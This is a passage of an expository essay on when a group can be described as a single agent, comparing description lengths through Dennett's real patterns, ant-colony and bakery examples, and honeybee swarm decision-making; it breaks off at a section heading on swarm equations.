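# When a group of agents can be described as one agent, and what the description costs

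## What it means to describe a group as one agent, and how to measure the description

People often describe a group as a single agent, which is anything that holds beliefs, has goals and acts on the two together. Newspapers report that a central bank fears inflation or that a trade union wants a shorter week, and readers know roughly what to expect next from either. Economists model a household as one shopper, and courts hold a company to what it intended. These descriptions are useful, but anyone can call any collection of things one agent, so we learn nothing about a group from the mere fact that it can be described this way.

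Suppose a chain has ten bakeries, and every evening each manager decides whether to cut the price of the leftover bread. After 100 evenings, an observer has recorded 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. A colleague summarizes the record by saying that the chain wants empty shelves at closing time and believes that rain keeps customers at home. This summary describes ten people as one agent with one goal and one belief. It is far shorter than the record, and it can be used to predict what the managers will do on a rainy day. But ten separate descriptions of the managers could also be used to predict this, and it isn't obvious that describing the chain as one agent is better. To find out, we need a way to measure the length of a description, and we need to choose carefully what to compare the summary with.

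### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) builds on his distinction between three strategies of prediction. The physical stance means predicting a system from the laws of physics and its present state. The design stance means assuming that a thing works as designed, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, whatever is inside the case. The intentional stance means ascribing beliefs and goals to a system and predicting that it will act rationally on them. One can easily predict from the intentional stance that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him. Predicting this from the physical stance is hopeless, because one would have to trace the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his nerves to his muscles.

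The system need not have one brain or one body. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes a later definition of Dennett's that covers any "person, animal, artifact, whatever". To apply it to a group, one has to state what counts as the group's observations and acts. For the bakeries, the observations can be weather reports and the acts can be price cuts. The stance requires only that the forecasts be accurate, though philosophers disagree about whether a group agent then exists in some fuller sense. *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) quotes Dennett's remark that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", while its success or failure is an objective matter.

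Unlike the parts of an alarm clock, the members of a group may already be agents. A member-level description gives each member's states and rules and the way the members interact. For the chain, it may well use the intentional stance ten times, once for each manager. A single-agent description gives the same group one set of beliefs, goals and actions, as when we say "the chain wants" something. The alternative to a single-agent description is therefore usually a description with ten agents in it, and seldom one in terms of physics.

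### Nine hundred dots

Dennett wanted to show that beliefs can be real without being objects in the head, and he started with a simpler example. He printed six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame. It prints each row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black bars, and then adds random noise that spoils some of the dots. The noise ranges from 1% in frame D to 50% in F, with 25% in A and C. The bars are plain in D and still visible in A, but F looks like speckle.

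Dennett tests whether the bars are really there by counting the bits needed to send a frame to somebody else, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. The verbatim record, or bit map, gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits for any frame. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, he counts a series as random if nothing much shorter than the verbatim record will reproduce it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Frame D has a real pattern because a much shorter description reproduces it: ten rows of ninety dots, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more.

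The margin by which the other frames pass depends on the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a plain list uses 10 bits for every wrong dot. A better code gives the number of wrong dots, *k*, and then identifies which set of *k* dots is wrong. This takes about 10 + log₂(900 choose *k*) bits in total.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Plain list of exceptions | Better code |
|---|---|---|---|
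| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 80 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 430 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 735 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 905 bits |

The rule for the bars adds a few dozen bits to each figure. With the plain list, the bars would no longer count as a real pattern at 10% noise, although anyone can see them at 25%, so the result depends heavily on the code. Dennett's test avoids this problem because it requires only that some shorter description exist.

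No code for the exceptions rescues F. When half the dots are wrong, a dot that the rule makes black is as likely to be white, and somebody who knows the rule still has 900 open questions. A different rule is unlikely to help. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames and fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand allows a saving of more than ten bits. (Strictly, a computer's "random" numbers come from a short program, as Dennett notes, and anyone who had that program and its starting value could send F in a few lines. With coin tosses instead, the result stands.)

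### The model and its mistakes

The test gives a yes or a no, but the same arithmetic yields a measure. Description length is the number of bits, rules or parameters that it takes to state a description, including the exceptions it gets wrong:

total length = length of the model + length of its exceptions.

This is the simplest form of the minimum description length principle. Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, presents the principle as a way of choosing between models, with roots in information theory. For the bakeries, the verbatim record takes 1,000 bits. Suppose that the policy "cut the price on rainy evenings" takes 50 bits to state, and that the managers depart from it 20 times. Identifying each departure among the 1,000 choices takes about 10 bits, so the total is 50 + 200 = 250 bits, a quarter of the verbatim record. We don't count the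 length of the weather record because every rival description may use it. With exceptions listed this way, the policy would stop saving bits at 95 departures.

Many predictions from the intentional stance narrow down what an agent might do but don't identify a single action. In chess, Dennett estimates, the stance can usually eliminate only nine in ten of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that reduces the information needed to specify the move from about 4.9 bits to 1.6.

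A longer rule with fewer exceptions may compete with a shorter rule that has more. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and dismisses his many lost bets as noise. Brown has found some order in that noise and loses only about 5% of his bets, but he has to do a lot of calculation. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern the real one. Which is preferable depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the gambler can spare. The two-part total measures the rule's length and its errors in the same unit, but it leaves out the calculation Brown has to do.

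If the group grows to twenty managers, they make 2,000 choices in the same period. The policy still takes 50 bits. At the same error rate there are 40 departures, now at 11 bits each, so the total is 490 bits. Describing the goal and the belief takes no extra bits for the new managers, but the list of departures grows with their number.

### What the single agent has to beat

The summary is shorter than the file, but that is too easy a test for a group. Suppose each manager cuts the price when it rains, independently of the other nine. Then "each manager cuts the price when it rains" is a member-level description. It takes 50 bits plus a few for the word "each", and it has the same 20 exceptions, so it also comes to about 250 bits. The saving of 750 bits is real, but it comes entirely from the managers' similarity to one another, and calling the chain one agent adds nothing to it.

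Now suppose the managers follow different rules. One cuts prices early, another never does so before seven, and a third sends surplus loaves by van to whichever shop has run out. Describing ten rules at 50 bits each, plus 100 bits for who telephones whom and what happens next, takes 600 bits. The observer only wants to know whether the chain as a whole ends the evening with unsold bread. The observer might describe the chain as one agent that wants to clear its shelves and succeeds unless rain starts after the ovens are on. Suppose this takes 50 bits, plus 30 to specify what the words refer to in the ten shops. If the description is wrong on 20 evenings in 1,000, listing the exceptions adds 200 bits, for a total of 280. That is less than half the 600 bits needed to describe the members separately, even if the member-level description is never wrong.

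The single-agent description loses its lead as the record grows. Over 10,000 evenings, the same error rate gives 200 exceptions at 14 bits each, so the single-agent description takes 2,880 bits, against 600 for the member-level account. An exact account is always shorter on a long enough record, because its length is fixed while the list of exceptions grows. Dennett concedes the parallel point about brains, that in the limit a neuroscientific description is bound to predict more than talk of beliefs does. In practice, the member-level account also makes errors, and a manager's 50-bit rule stops applying when that manager leaves.

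The 30 bits for spelling out what the words refer to were a guess, and a different number could change the result of the comparison. This translation fixes which facts about the members count as which belief, goal or action of the single agent. Dennett's main example, John Conway's Game of Life, shows why it is needed. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. A large enough configuration can act as a computer and play chess against itself. Somebody who knows this can forecast the next move as they would a human player's, but only after fixing which clumps of cells stand for which moves, because otherwise "it will take the queen" doesn't predict the state of any particular cell.

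The key doesn't have to pair each member of the group with a part of the single agent, as it would if we described an ant colony as an animal and each ant as a paw. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) considers a box of fluid with about 10²⁴ atoms. Describing the atoms takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities, while describing the fluid takes a few smooth functions. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to broad, slowly varying features of the atoms' distribution, and no atom corresponds to any piece of the fluid.

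If we don't count the length of the translation, we can hide any amount of information in it. Suppose the single-agent description is "on evening 1 the chain was in mood 7", and the translation lists what each of the ten shops does in mood 7. The description is then only a few bits long, but the translation contains the whole file. Dennett deals with a similar trick in a footnote, where someone proposes to send a frame in almost no bits by sending only its name, "F". A general system needs a different name for every possible 900-dot frame, and such names run to 900 bits.

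According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2021), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the compression test ignores the interpretation that data often need before they show a pattern. The more complex that interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In one cautionary example, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and obtained a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. Counting the translation as part of the description's length, as above, largely answers the objection. It also makes the test harder for groups to pass, because their "beliefs" usually need more interpretation than a person's.

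Any group can be described as one agent whose state is the list of all its members' states and whose rule combines all their rules and interactions. This description makes the same predictions as the member-level account because it contains the same information. It is therefore no shorter, and each new member adds a full member's description to it. Writing it as a single undivided table makes it much longer. If each of ten managers can be in any of four states, the group has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, and the table needs a row for each.

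### Short to state, long to compute

Prediction cost is the computation needed to get a prediction from a description, and it can be large even when the description is short. The law of the Game of Life fits into two sentences, but using it to predict the chess-playing configuration means following what Dennett estimates to be a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. With the intentional stance, one instead asks what White's best move is, which a decent player can work out in their head.

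Ascribing goals doesn't always make prediction easy. "It plays to win" is a short description, but in a hard position the winning move may take hours to find. The same is true of a group. "The ten managers set prices so as to maximise their joint profit" is one line long, yet predicting prices from it may take more calculation than predicting the behaviour of ten people with simple habits. Dennett ranks physical predictions as the most reliable and intentional ones as requiring the least effort, which fits cases where the rational act is easy to see.

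### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to choose between the stances. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs to serve a goal. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which the observer divides among particular devices or particular goals. The observer then updates these probabilities according to how probable each device or goal makes the observed behaviour. In the most general version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. The negative base-2 logarithm of this weight times the probability the device gives the behaviour is ℓ plus a penalty for improbable behaviour, which is the two-part length again.

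Their informal examples are a falling stone, a thermostat, and the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict. The thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device ("heat when it is too cold") or as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature"). Describing the AlphaGo network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. The intentional description, "it wants to win at go", takes a few words, even though the network merely reacts to the position on the board.

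In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which allows 4²⁴ rules. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional slips. They report their scores in natural logarithms. The scores for three of the paths, converted to bits and shown next to the 2 bits per move of a verbatim record, are as follows.

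| Path | Verbatim | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 moves | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The best route to the blue balloon was 36 moves, so the triangle wasted nearly half its moves, but describing it by its goal was still shortest. On another path, the triangle changed its target halfway. Describing that path took 133 bits when the triangle was treated as an agent with one fixed goal, 93 as a device, and 44 as an agent that may change its goal. Allowing for changes of goal matters for groups, because a group whose majority changes can look incoherent to anyone who assumes it has one goal throughout.

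For the random path, the calculation gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device, but both descriptions are longer than the verbatim record. As in frame F, the probability only compares two descriptions that fail to shorten the record. A comparison between stances therefore needs to include the verbatim record as well. For a group, it also needs to include a description with several agents, which Orseau and colleagues, who assume a single clearly identified system, leave out.

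They also point out a weakness in measuring only the length of a description. Adding a general planning program to an agent's goal turns the agent description into a device description, so the device description is never longer by more than the length of that program. They propose counting computing time too, so that the measure again includes the computation needed for prediction.

### Goals that fit anything

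Very many sets of beliefs and goals fit a given system, according to McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system purely by its behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs. To interpret the system, an observer invents an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more probable. The invented environment need not resemble the real one.

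On these terms every system has some interpretation. The simplest is that the system believes it will succeed whatever it does, which makes any behaviour optimal. This is a vacuous ascription, meaning a belief or goal that fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. If a system never acts by chance, an observer can ascribe a belief that looks more impressive, which is that the first departure from what the system in fact does will destroy all hope of success. The system's actual behaviour is then the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that some goal can single out a behaviour in this way if and only if the behaviour involves no chance.

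The recipe works for any such system because the observer copies the behaviour into the belief. For the bakeries' file, the first ascription takes almost no bits to state but leaves 1,000 bits of exceptions, while the second takes about 1,000 bits to state and leaves no exceptions. Both total about 1,000 bits, so neither is shorter than the file itself.

McGregor and colleagues do not use such a measure. They write that their framework does not yet provide a way to determine which of the permissible ascriptions is better or more natural, and they leave the case of several interacting systems to future work. They present their theorem as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, and the companion paper questions whether behaviour can in principle separate agents from non-agents. The point looks decisive against a yes-or-no test of agency, but it has less force against a comparison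 of description lengths, because a contrived goal takes longer to describe.

Penalizing longer descriptions still leaves more than one sensible interpretation. Dennett describes two observers whose accounts of the beliefs of a woman called Ella are equally compact and have been equally reliable over the years, but who disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even her death need not settle which account was better, since each has led to some wrong predictions, and Dennett holds that there need not be a deeper fact about which is right. Two analysts of the bakery chain could be in the same position, one saying that it wants empty shelves and the other that it wants to undercut the supermarket.

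### Whether compression marks off the real patterns

Dennett read high-level models as compressed versions of low-level behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for the compression test. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026), a chapter in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (edited by Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Don Ross, MIT Press), makes a more sweeping objection. It starts from the two-part description, a formula plus a record of the discrepancies. How well a formula compresses a dataset depends partly on the discrepancies, which come from whatever other causes are at work. Suppose that one cause produces pattern P, that nothing produces pattern Q, and that P gives the shorter description. If the other causes change while the cause of P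 stays the same, the new noise can make Q give the shorter description. The test then gives a different result for P, although the cause of P is still producing it.

McAllister also rejects prediction as a test of whether a pattern is real. He argues that any pattern can be found in any new dataset with some amount of noise, so a failed prediction shows only that the noise has increased, and any threshold for too much noise is arbitrary. He concludes that "if any pattern is real, then all patterns must be", and that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world.

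Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, answers critics who invent perverse patterns that meet the bare definition by saying that the definition was never meant to rule substantive cases in or out. That is fair, but it means we need some other way to sort the cases. Ladyman gives the best reply in *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter in the same volume. He keeps compression as a mark of useful science. The ideal gas laws use three quantities to describe a system that has about 10²³, with some loss, since nobody can recover the molecules from the pressure. But he thinks the Game of Life misleads as a model because its gliders, the small shapes that travel across the grid, show up in only one kind of data, while real objects show up in several. Physicists came to accept atoms when quite different methods of counting them agreed. If a pattern merely happens to compress one dataset,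 there is no reason to expect it to reappear in an independent measurement or to correctly predict what would happen if things were different.

McAllister's rearranged surroundings show that a description length applies only to particular data under particular conditions. We can still compare the single-agent and member-level descriptions of a group, because both describe the same data with the same noise. But one good score is weak evidence for the single-agent description. That description should also hold when someone changes the group from outside, which is part of what researchers now study as causal abstraction, and it should fit records that weren't used to form it. For example, if a bakery chain believes that rain keeps customers at home, it should bake fewer loaves and schedule fewer assistants when rain is forecast. An observer can check both without looking at prices.

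## An ant colony described as one animal with many paws

Many ants leave a scent on the ground they walk over, and other ants follow it. The scent is a pheromone, a substance that one animal releases and others of its species react to. Someone watching a busy trail might say that the colony knows where the food is, which could be just a figure of speech. Bosse and Treur (2006), in *Formal Interpretation of a Multi-Agent Society As a Single Agent*, gave this way of talking an exact meaning. They described the same foraging process as three ants and as a single animal with three paws, and translated between the two descriptions. They list every rule in both, so we can count what the single-animal description saves.

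### Three ants on a graph

The ants live on a graph of eight locations, A to H, with ten edges. The nest is at A and the food is at F. All three ants start at the nest, and no edge has pheromone at first. An ant drops pheromone on each edge it walks along, and the pheromone fades over time. Where three edges meet, an ant arriving by one takes whichever of the other two has more pheromone or, if neither has any, the one its built-in preference favours. An ant picks up food at F and drops it at A.

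Each rule has the form "if this state holds for a while, that state follows after a certain delay", so a computer can run the list as a program. Bosse, Jonker and colleagues (2004) used this approach to simulate more than three ants, and as many as 50, in *Simulation and Analysis of Shared Extended Mind*. Their software then checked the simulation records for properties of the whole process, such as whether more than one ant delivered food to the nest.

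The simulated ants never make errors or act at random, so neither description has exceptions to list. We only need to compare the rules and the translation.

### The translation, item by item

Bosse and Treur use 15 kinds of statement to describe the ants and 13 to describe the animal. In plain words, and with a few similar entries merged, they match up like this:

| Three ants | One animal |
|---|---|
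| An edge has a certain level of pheromone | The animal believes that the edge has a certain level of relevance |
| An ant is at a location or on an edge | A paw is at a location or on an edge |
| An ant is carrying food | A paw is carrying food |
| The map, and each ant's preferred edges | The same map, and each paw's preferred edges |
| An ant observes where it is | The animal observes where its paw is |
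| An ant observes the pheromone on an edge | (nothing) |
| An ant sets off for an edge or a location | The animal moves a paw to an edge or a location |
| An ant drops pheromone | (nothing) |
| An ant picks up or drops food | The animal picks up or drops food with a paw |

The model works even though the animal is a strange one, with no body connecting its paws. They wander separately, so one may be at the nest while another is at the food. Suppose ant 2 arrives at a junction where one edge ahead has a pheromone level of 3 and the other has a level of 1, and that every level loses a tenth at each step and a passing ant adds 1.

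In the ant version, ant 2 observes its position and the pheromone levels on the two edges, which are 3 and 1. It sets off along the edge with the higher level. It then observes that it is on that edge, drops pheromone and heads for the far end. The level on that edge rises to 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7, while the level on the other edge, which no ant used, falls to 0.9.

In the animal version, the animal observes that paw 2 is at the junction. It already believes that one edge has relevance 3 and the other has relevance 1, so it moves the paw onto the first edge. It then observes the paw there. The relevance it assigns to that edge rises to 3.7, and the relevance it assigns to the other fades to 0.9. Then it moves the paw to the far end of the edge.

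The positions and the numbers are the same in both versions, and so is an oversight in the rules. The rules for a three-way junction cover two clean edges or two edges with unequal levels, but not two edges with equal levels above zero. Neither an ant nor a paw would have a next move in that case.

### Why the translation runs in one direction

An ant must mark the ground before another ant can smell the trail and follow it. The single animal that the colony is described as doesn't need to mark or smell anything, because its belief is internal and directly affects its choices.

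Bosse and Treur make the same point with a more general scheme. A single agent observes three facts, which put it in a mental state that makes it act. In the group version, three agents each observe one fact and act on the world, and a fourth agent, which has no internal states, observes the result and acts. The single agent's mental state corresponds to a state of the world in the group version, which also needs three acts to produce that state and one observation to detect it.

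Every statement about the animal can therefore be translated into a statement about the ants, but some statements about the ants, such as "ant 2 smells pheromone at level 3", have no counterpart for the animal. Bosse and Treur call this an isomorphic embedding in one direction, meaning that the whole structure of the animal is also found among the ants.

The leftovers cause no problems as long as the ants follow their rules, since an ant at a junction always smells the edges and an ant on an edge always marks it. They can matter when someone interferes. If an experimenter wipes an edge clean, the animal loses its belief about that edge, and the two versions still agree. But if the experimenter blocks ant 2's antennae, we delete one kind of observation in the ant version, and ant 2 stops following trails. The animal, however, still has all its beliefs, and there is nothing between them and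 paw 2 that we could switch off. We could add a state, "paw 2 is cut off from the beliefs", but that would reintroduce the ant's sense of smell under another name.

### From single states to rules and whole histories

To translate a rule, Bosse and Treur translate its two halves and keep the arrow between them. If φ stands for the translation, then

φ(α → β) = φ(α) → φ(β).

"Not", "for every" and "there is" also stay in place, so "for every paw" becomes "for every ant". The rule "if the animal starts to move a paw to an edge, the paw is then on that edge" becomes "if an ant sets off for an edge, it is then on that edge", which is already one of the ant rules. Thirteen of the animal's 16 rules have a single ant rule as their counterpart. Each of the other three corresponds to a pair:

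| Rule for the animal | Pair of rules for the ants |
|---|---|
| Choose a paw's next edge by comparing beliefs | Smell the levels; choose the next edge by comparing them |
| A belief grows when a paw is on the edge | An ant on an edge drops pheromone; drops raise the level |
| A belief fades when no paw is on the edge | An ant on an edge drops pheromone; without drops, the level falls |

The same recipe works for statements about a whole run. "At some time, some paw is at a location with food" becomes "at some time, some ant is at a location with food", so a claim that the animal succeeds has a definite meaning for the colony.

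Bosse and Treur leave open whether the translation also preserves implications, that is, whether φ(A₁) to φ(Aₙ) together imply φ(B) whenever the animal's rules A₁ to Aₙ together imply an overall property B. If it does, and if the colony obeys the translated rules, we can prove a result about the animal, which has fewer rules, and then apply it to the colony.

Changing names can't break an implication that holds by logic alone, so the answer looks favourable for the ants. It is harder to show that the ant rules imply the translated rules. For example, the translated rule for fading is that pheromone fades when no ant is on the edge. The ant rules are that pheromone fades when no ant drops any, and that an ant on an edge drops some. Deriving the translated rule also requires that ants never mark an edge they aren't on, which isn't one of the rules. This holds in a simulation where nothing happens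 without a rule, but a proof would need it as an extra premise. The delays also have to match, because an ant smells and then moves, while the animal just moves.

### What the single animal saves

Describing the colony as separate ants takes 18 rules, and describing it as one animal takes 16. The animal doesn't need the rules for smelling and dropping pheromone, so its description has one ninth fewer rules. Some rules have several if-then clauses. The rule for choosing an edge has six in both versions, and the rule for strengthening a trail has three, for one, two or three ants on the same edge. If we count every clause separately, the totals are 26 for the ants and 24 for the animal.

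Even this small lead is doubtful once we count the translation, which has 13 entries when written out in full. A shorter version ("for 'paw' read 'ant', and for 'belief' read 'pheromone'") might take two lines, but that would still cancel most of the saving from the two missing rules.

Adding ants doesn't make the one-animal description shorter relative to the many-ant one. Most of the rules apply to any ant and don't change, but every new ant needs a starting position and a set of preferred edges, and so does every new paw. The rule for strengthening a trail becomes very long in both versions. As Bosse and Treur write it, it has a separate clause for each number of ants that might share an edge, and each clause mentions all the ants and states that they are different from one another. For 50 ants, that makes 50 clauses, each covering 1,225 pairs. A better notation replaces all of them with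 one line, "multiply the level by the decay rate and add a fixed amount for each ant on the edge", and shortens both versions equally.

The information needed to state what every ant is doing at a given moment also grows. An ant can be on one of ten edges, heading in either direction, or at a location that it reached by one of the edges. That makes about 40 possibilities, or 80 when we include whether it is carrying food, so specifying what one ant is doing takes 6.3 bits. Adding 8 bits for the level on each edge gives the following totals.

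| Members | Ants, or paws | Pheromone, or beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 bits | 80 bits | 99 bits |
| 50 | 316 bits | 80 bits | 396 bits |
| 1,000 | 6,322 bits | 80 bits | 6,402 bits |

The animal's beliefs are ten numbers that take 80 bits in total, whatever the size of the colony, so a larger colony lengthens the description only by adding paws. The same ten numbers appear in the description of the colony as separate ants, where they are called pheromone, so calling them beliefs doesn't save any bits.

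In one respect, the description of the animal grows a little more slowly than the description of the ants. Of the 15 kinds of statement in the ant version, 12 are about a particular ant, while 10 of the animal's 13 are about a particular paw. A complete record of a run therefore gains up to 12 kinds of entry with each new ant and up to 10 with each new paw. But anyone who knows the ants' positions and the levels can work out the two extra kinds, smelling and marking. The redescription is exact, and it grows with the colony almost as fast as the original.

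### Can a trail be a belief?

Bosse and Treur call the pheromone a belief, relying on *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers argue that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job we would call thinking had it happened inside.

In Clark and Chalmers's main example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

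One could instead say that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook, and that the notebook has 53rd Street in it. Clark and Chalmers reply that every explanation of what Otto does would then need an extra term for the notebook, which is pointlessly complex. "In an explanation, simplicity is power," they write. This is an argument from description length, and in the ant model the extra length can be counted, because treating the pheromone as something outside the agent adds two rules to the 16.

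Clark and Chalmers also name four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. Bosse and colleagues apply these four features to their ants. An ant always senses the pheromone before choosing a direction, the pheromone is right there at each location, the choice always depends on it, and earlier ants put it there. The first three features hold, though only because the model's rules make the ants behave that way. The fourth fits poorly, because an ant in the model marks every edge it walks along, whether or not it has found anything, and this is hardly an endorsement. The poor fit may not matter much, since Clark and Chalmers call their fourth condition arguable.

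In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reject this line of argument. They accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", concluding that something is part of a mind because it is causally connected to one. On this view, the trail affects what ants do without being part of anybody's thinking. They also hold that cognitive states must have content that isn't derived from anything else. The ink in Otto's notebook fails this test because it refers to 53rd Street only because of the conventions of written English. Pheromone seems to do better, since ants don't follow it by convention, but the coupling objection applies equally to both.

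The two descriptions give the same predictions, so anyone who only wants to predict the ants can ignore this dispute. The argument from simplicity is also weak here. In Otto's case, the extra term appears in one explanation after another, but for the ants it amounts to two rules, and the translation adds about as much complexity as those rules do.

### Whose belief it would be

Any ant can read the trail, so it doesn't belong to one ant the way the notebook belongs to Otto. Sims (2025), in *Traces of thinking*, examines this problem with a slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, which leaves a trail of slime as it looks for food. Some researchers call the slime its external memory. If two of these organisms share a dish, each reacts to the other's slime exactly as it reacts to its own, so it isn't clear whose memory the slime is.

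Sims rejects the idea that the slime is the pair's joint memory, because the two are competitors and what one fails to find is left for the other. Termites, by contrast, build their mound together by dropping pellets where they smell pheromone from earlier pellets, and if the building fails, every termite is in danger. Sims considers the colony a group agent because evolution has shaped the termites' responses to serve this shared task.

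Bosse and Treur's method doesn't detect this difference. We could describe two rival slime moulds as one animal with two paws, call the slime its beliefs, and get a translation just as exact as the one for ants. The method needs only members that leave marks and react to them, so an exact translation is poor evidence that the members belong together, although we have other evidence for ants.

Philosophers disagree about how much of a mind those other grounds support. Wilson, in *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, suspects that we need to credit insect colonies with some mental abilities of their own. A bee colony can match its number of foragers to the richness of a food source, and it is implausible that any single bee can. Wilson also cites the philosopher Bryce Huebner, who grants such colonies a minimal kind of mind but thinks it misleading to ascribe beliefs and desires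 to them. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* is more sceptical about groups in general. It argues that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the result, even if none of them could have done it alone.

### What the trail is about

A belief has to be about something, and *Collective Representational Content for Shared Extended Mind* (Bosse, Jonker and colleagues, 2006) proposes formal definitions of what a shared external state represents. The paper applies these definitions to simulated ants and to people who communicate through their surroundings, and checks the proposed relations against records of the simulations.

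For the three ants, the rule for updating the trail already tells us what a level stands for. If nₜ is the number of ants on an edge at step t, and the edge started clean, its pheromone level is

amount per ant × (nₜ + decay × nₜ₋₁ + decay² × nₜ₋₂ + …).

The pheromone level on an edge is a count of the whole colony's past visits, with older visits given less weight and no record of which ant went where. It therefore measures traffic, and it carries information about food only if the routes that lead to food are also the busy ones. The term "relevance" overstates this, especially early on, when the ants have only followed their built-in preferences.

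A later model ties the trail more closely to food. *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) simulates between 10 and 70 ants in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The food changes arms every 500 steps in a 2,000-step run. An ant leaves pheromone only on its way home after finding food, as red wood ants seem to do, whereas Argentine ants can also mark the ground on their way out. After the food moves, the old trail still leads to the empty arm. It is natural to say that the colony has a false belief and to predict that ants will keep visiting that arm for a while. This prediction covers many ants without mentioning any one of them.

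In *Active Inferants*, Friedman and colleagues instead attribute beliefs to each ant. They use active inference, a theory that treats perceiving, learning and acting as approximate Bayesian inference, and they note that their decision model describes "a single simulated ant forager, not the colony as an entity". Each ant prefers denser pheromone and uses it as evidence, whereas Bosse and Treur treat the pheromone as a belief of the whole animal. Other researchers, whom Friedman and colleagues cite, describe the colony as a "Bayesian superorganism" that combines what its foragers come across into an estimate of where the food is.

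### An animal with beliefs and no goals

Bosse and Treur acknowledge that they ascribe only beliefs. They expect the method to extend to desires and intentions, but leave this to further research.

This omission explains much of why their description stays so long. The animal with three paws has no goal from which we could work out its moves, so the rules have to specify every one, including what to do at a junction with two clean edges. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a device with a memory than to an agent.

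If we describe the colony as having a goal, we might say "the colony wants to bring food from F to A, and it uses the route that it believes to be best". This description takes one sentence and ten numbers, whether there are three ants or a thousand. Once the trails have settled, we may well be able to use it to predict which way most of the ants will go, but not where ant 2 is. Bosse and Treur's description of the colony as one animal does include ant 2's position, which is why it needs another paw for every ant that joins the colony.

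## A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site

In spring, a honeybee colony may divide. The queen leaves with several thousand workers, who hang in a cluster near the old hive for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. Then the whole swarm flies to one site. To predict only where the swarm will go and how soon, an observer doesn't need to model each bee. Biologists describe the swarm as one animal that gathers evidence about the sites, wants the best one, and acts when the evidence is strong enough. Neuroscientists give much the same account of a monkey judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving.

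### How the scouts decide

A scout that finds a promising hollow returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the site is. The better she judges the site to be, the more she dances. Some of the bees that follow her dance then inspect the site and dance for it too. When enough scouts have committed to one site (a quorum), they make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for the flight.

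Scouts also get one another to stop dancing. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, filmed bees giving dancers the stop signal, a short vibration delivered with a head butt. One signal usually has no visible effect, but several make a dancer more likely to stop. Of 40 dancers filmed close up, 23 received a total of 109 signals, and they stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began.

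The team then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the piping began, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, so scouts were now stopping dancers for both boxes. In two more swarms, which were offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% in the swarms offered two. The pattern is clear, although four swarms is a small sample and nobody knows how a scout recognises which site another bee is advertising.

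### Two equations for several hundred bees

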